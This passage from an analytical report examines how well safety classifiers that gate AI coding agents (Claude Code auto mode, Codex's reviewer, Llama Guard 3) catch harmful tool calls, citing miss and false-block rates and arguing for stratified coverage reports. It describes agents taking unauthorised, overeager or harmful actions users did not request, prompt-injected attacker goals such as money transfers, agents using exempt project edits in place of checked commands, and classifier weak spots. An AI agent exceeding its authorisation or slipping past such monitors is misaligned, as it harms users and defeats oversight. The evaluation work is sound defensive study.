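The stress test has its own limits. Ji and colleagues used one agent model and ran each request once. A language model judged whether each action was authorised, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 44 of 50. The row for restarting services contains only four unauthorised actions, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. The row provides better evidence about false blocks because it contains 40 authorised restarts, of which the classifier blocked 13, or 32.5%. In their text, Ji and colleagues report this rate as 29.5%, which is 13 divided by all 44 restarts.

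Codex's automatic reviewer never sees actions that stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI counts them as approved in its effective approval rate of 99.93%, which it presents as a measure of usability. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. A coverage report would list unchecked actions separately, along with any safeguard against them, such as the sandbox in Codex or version history in Claude Code.

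### Newer results

Anthropic's tests from August are larger, but none repeats the measurement on real overeager actions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, which reduced its miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

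Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Unlike the other August tests, this one provides evidence from actual use, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. For example, if the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions, 6 of them with serious harm, and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, 7 of them with serious harm, auto mode would have the lower percentage (2.3% compared with 6%) but one more session with serious harm. Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged to rule this out.

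A report should also name the exact model and version tested. Wu and colleagues found that auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of their dangerous tasks, but they used Anthropic's rules with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Anthropic's own model might have done better or worse.

### Llama Guard 3 on two kinds of violation

Differences this large also occur outside auto mode. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, on two sets of agent behaviour. One was a curated set of 60 tool calls, some of which destroyed data or broke rules on matters such as privacy or payments. The other contained 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary user requests from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on office agents.

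| Set | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Curated tool calls | 15% | 9% |
| AgentDojo | 46% | 10% |

The false-block rates are nearly equal, so the model wasn't just stricter on the curated set. With 35 harmful cases, the interval for the 46% runs from about 30% to 62%. Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard 3's categories of harmful content only partly match the rules that agents break. For example, an instruction to send money to a particular account contains nothing offensive, but it is harmful if an attacker wrote it.

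The labels may also account for some of the misses. Ray gave the model each instruction without the surrounding session, and several of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own. They are labeled as violations because an attacker wrote them, which the model couldn't see.

Liu and colleagues found a similar spread in chat moderation in 2024. Llama Guard 3 missed 50% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat but only 3.7% of the harmful responses in HarmBench. It did better on HarmBench partly because it flagged responses there more readily, including 35.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 5% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat.

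Good results on text don't establish that a system is safe when it uses tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) finds that how often a model refuses harmful requests in text is a poor guide to how safely it calls tools, though the paper examines the models that act as agents, not the classifiers that check them. When a developer applies a chat classifier to commands, the column for harmful examples should therefore start empty, however well the classifier did on chat.

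### Objections to coverage reports

Strata are partly arbitrary, and a different grouping can change the conclusion. In the stress test, the miss rate fell from 94% for requests that named a single target to 78% for the broadest ones. Part of this fall arose because the mix of tasks changed, not because the classifier was better at noticing broad actions. Within the job-cancellation task, the rates for three increasingly broad kinds of request were 57%, 46% and 58%.

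The company can limit this problem by fixing the strata before it sees the results and publishing the counts, so that others can regroup them. It also has to avoid dividing its examples too finely. If it spread 300 harmful examples over 30 strata, each would have only ten, too few to certify a low miss rate.

Still, some divisions matter however the actions are grouped. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-risk environments and 34.8% in high-risk ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Pooling every action into one group is also a choice of strata, and it would hide this difference.

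Another objection is that a report can't have a row for a danger nobody has thought of. The company can add a row for actions that don't fit any other and have engineers examine them regularly. The engineers could also check a random sample of all actions, in case the software has put some in the wrong row. But remote deletions are only 0.3% of the actions in the example, so a sample of 300 would have a 41% chance of containing none. Neither method reveals commands the agent hasn't proposed yet.

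Outside testers can find some of the missing rows. Anthropic had disclosed the exemption for project edits, but only an independent test showed how often an agent might use such edits instead of a command.

A published report could also help attackers by showing them where the classifier is weakest. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which measures unsafe tool calls by several leading models, acknowledges that its rankings could help an attacker choose a model. It therefore reports overall failure rates and patterns without instructions for exploiting a particular model. The company could similarly publish its rows and counts but keep the test commands and thresholds private. It could give the full details to auditors or large customers.

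Secrecy provides little protection against an attacker who can use the product. Ji and colleagues' test sessions cost $16.09, so anyone with a similar budget could look for weak strata. The company can also deal with a weakness before publishing it. In the example, the classifier abstains on every remote deletion, so the empty row shows where the company lacks evidence without giving an attacker a command the classifier would allow.
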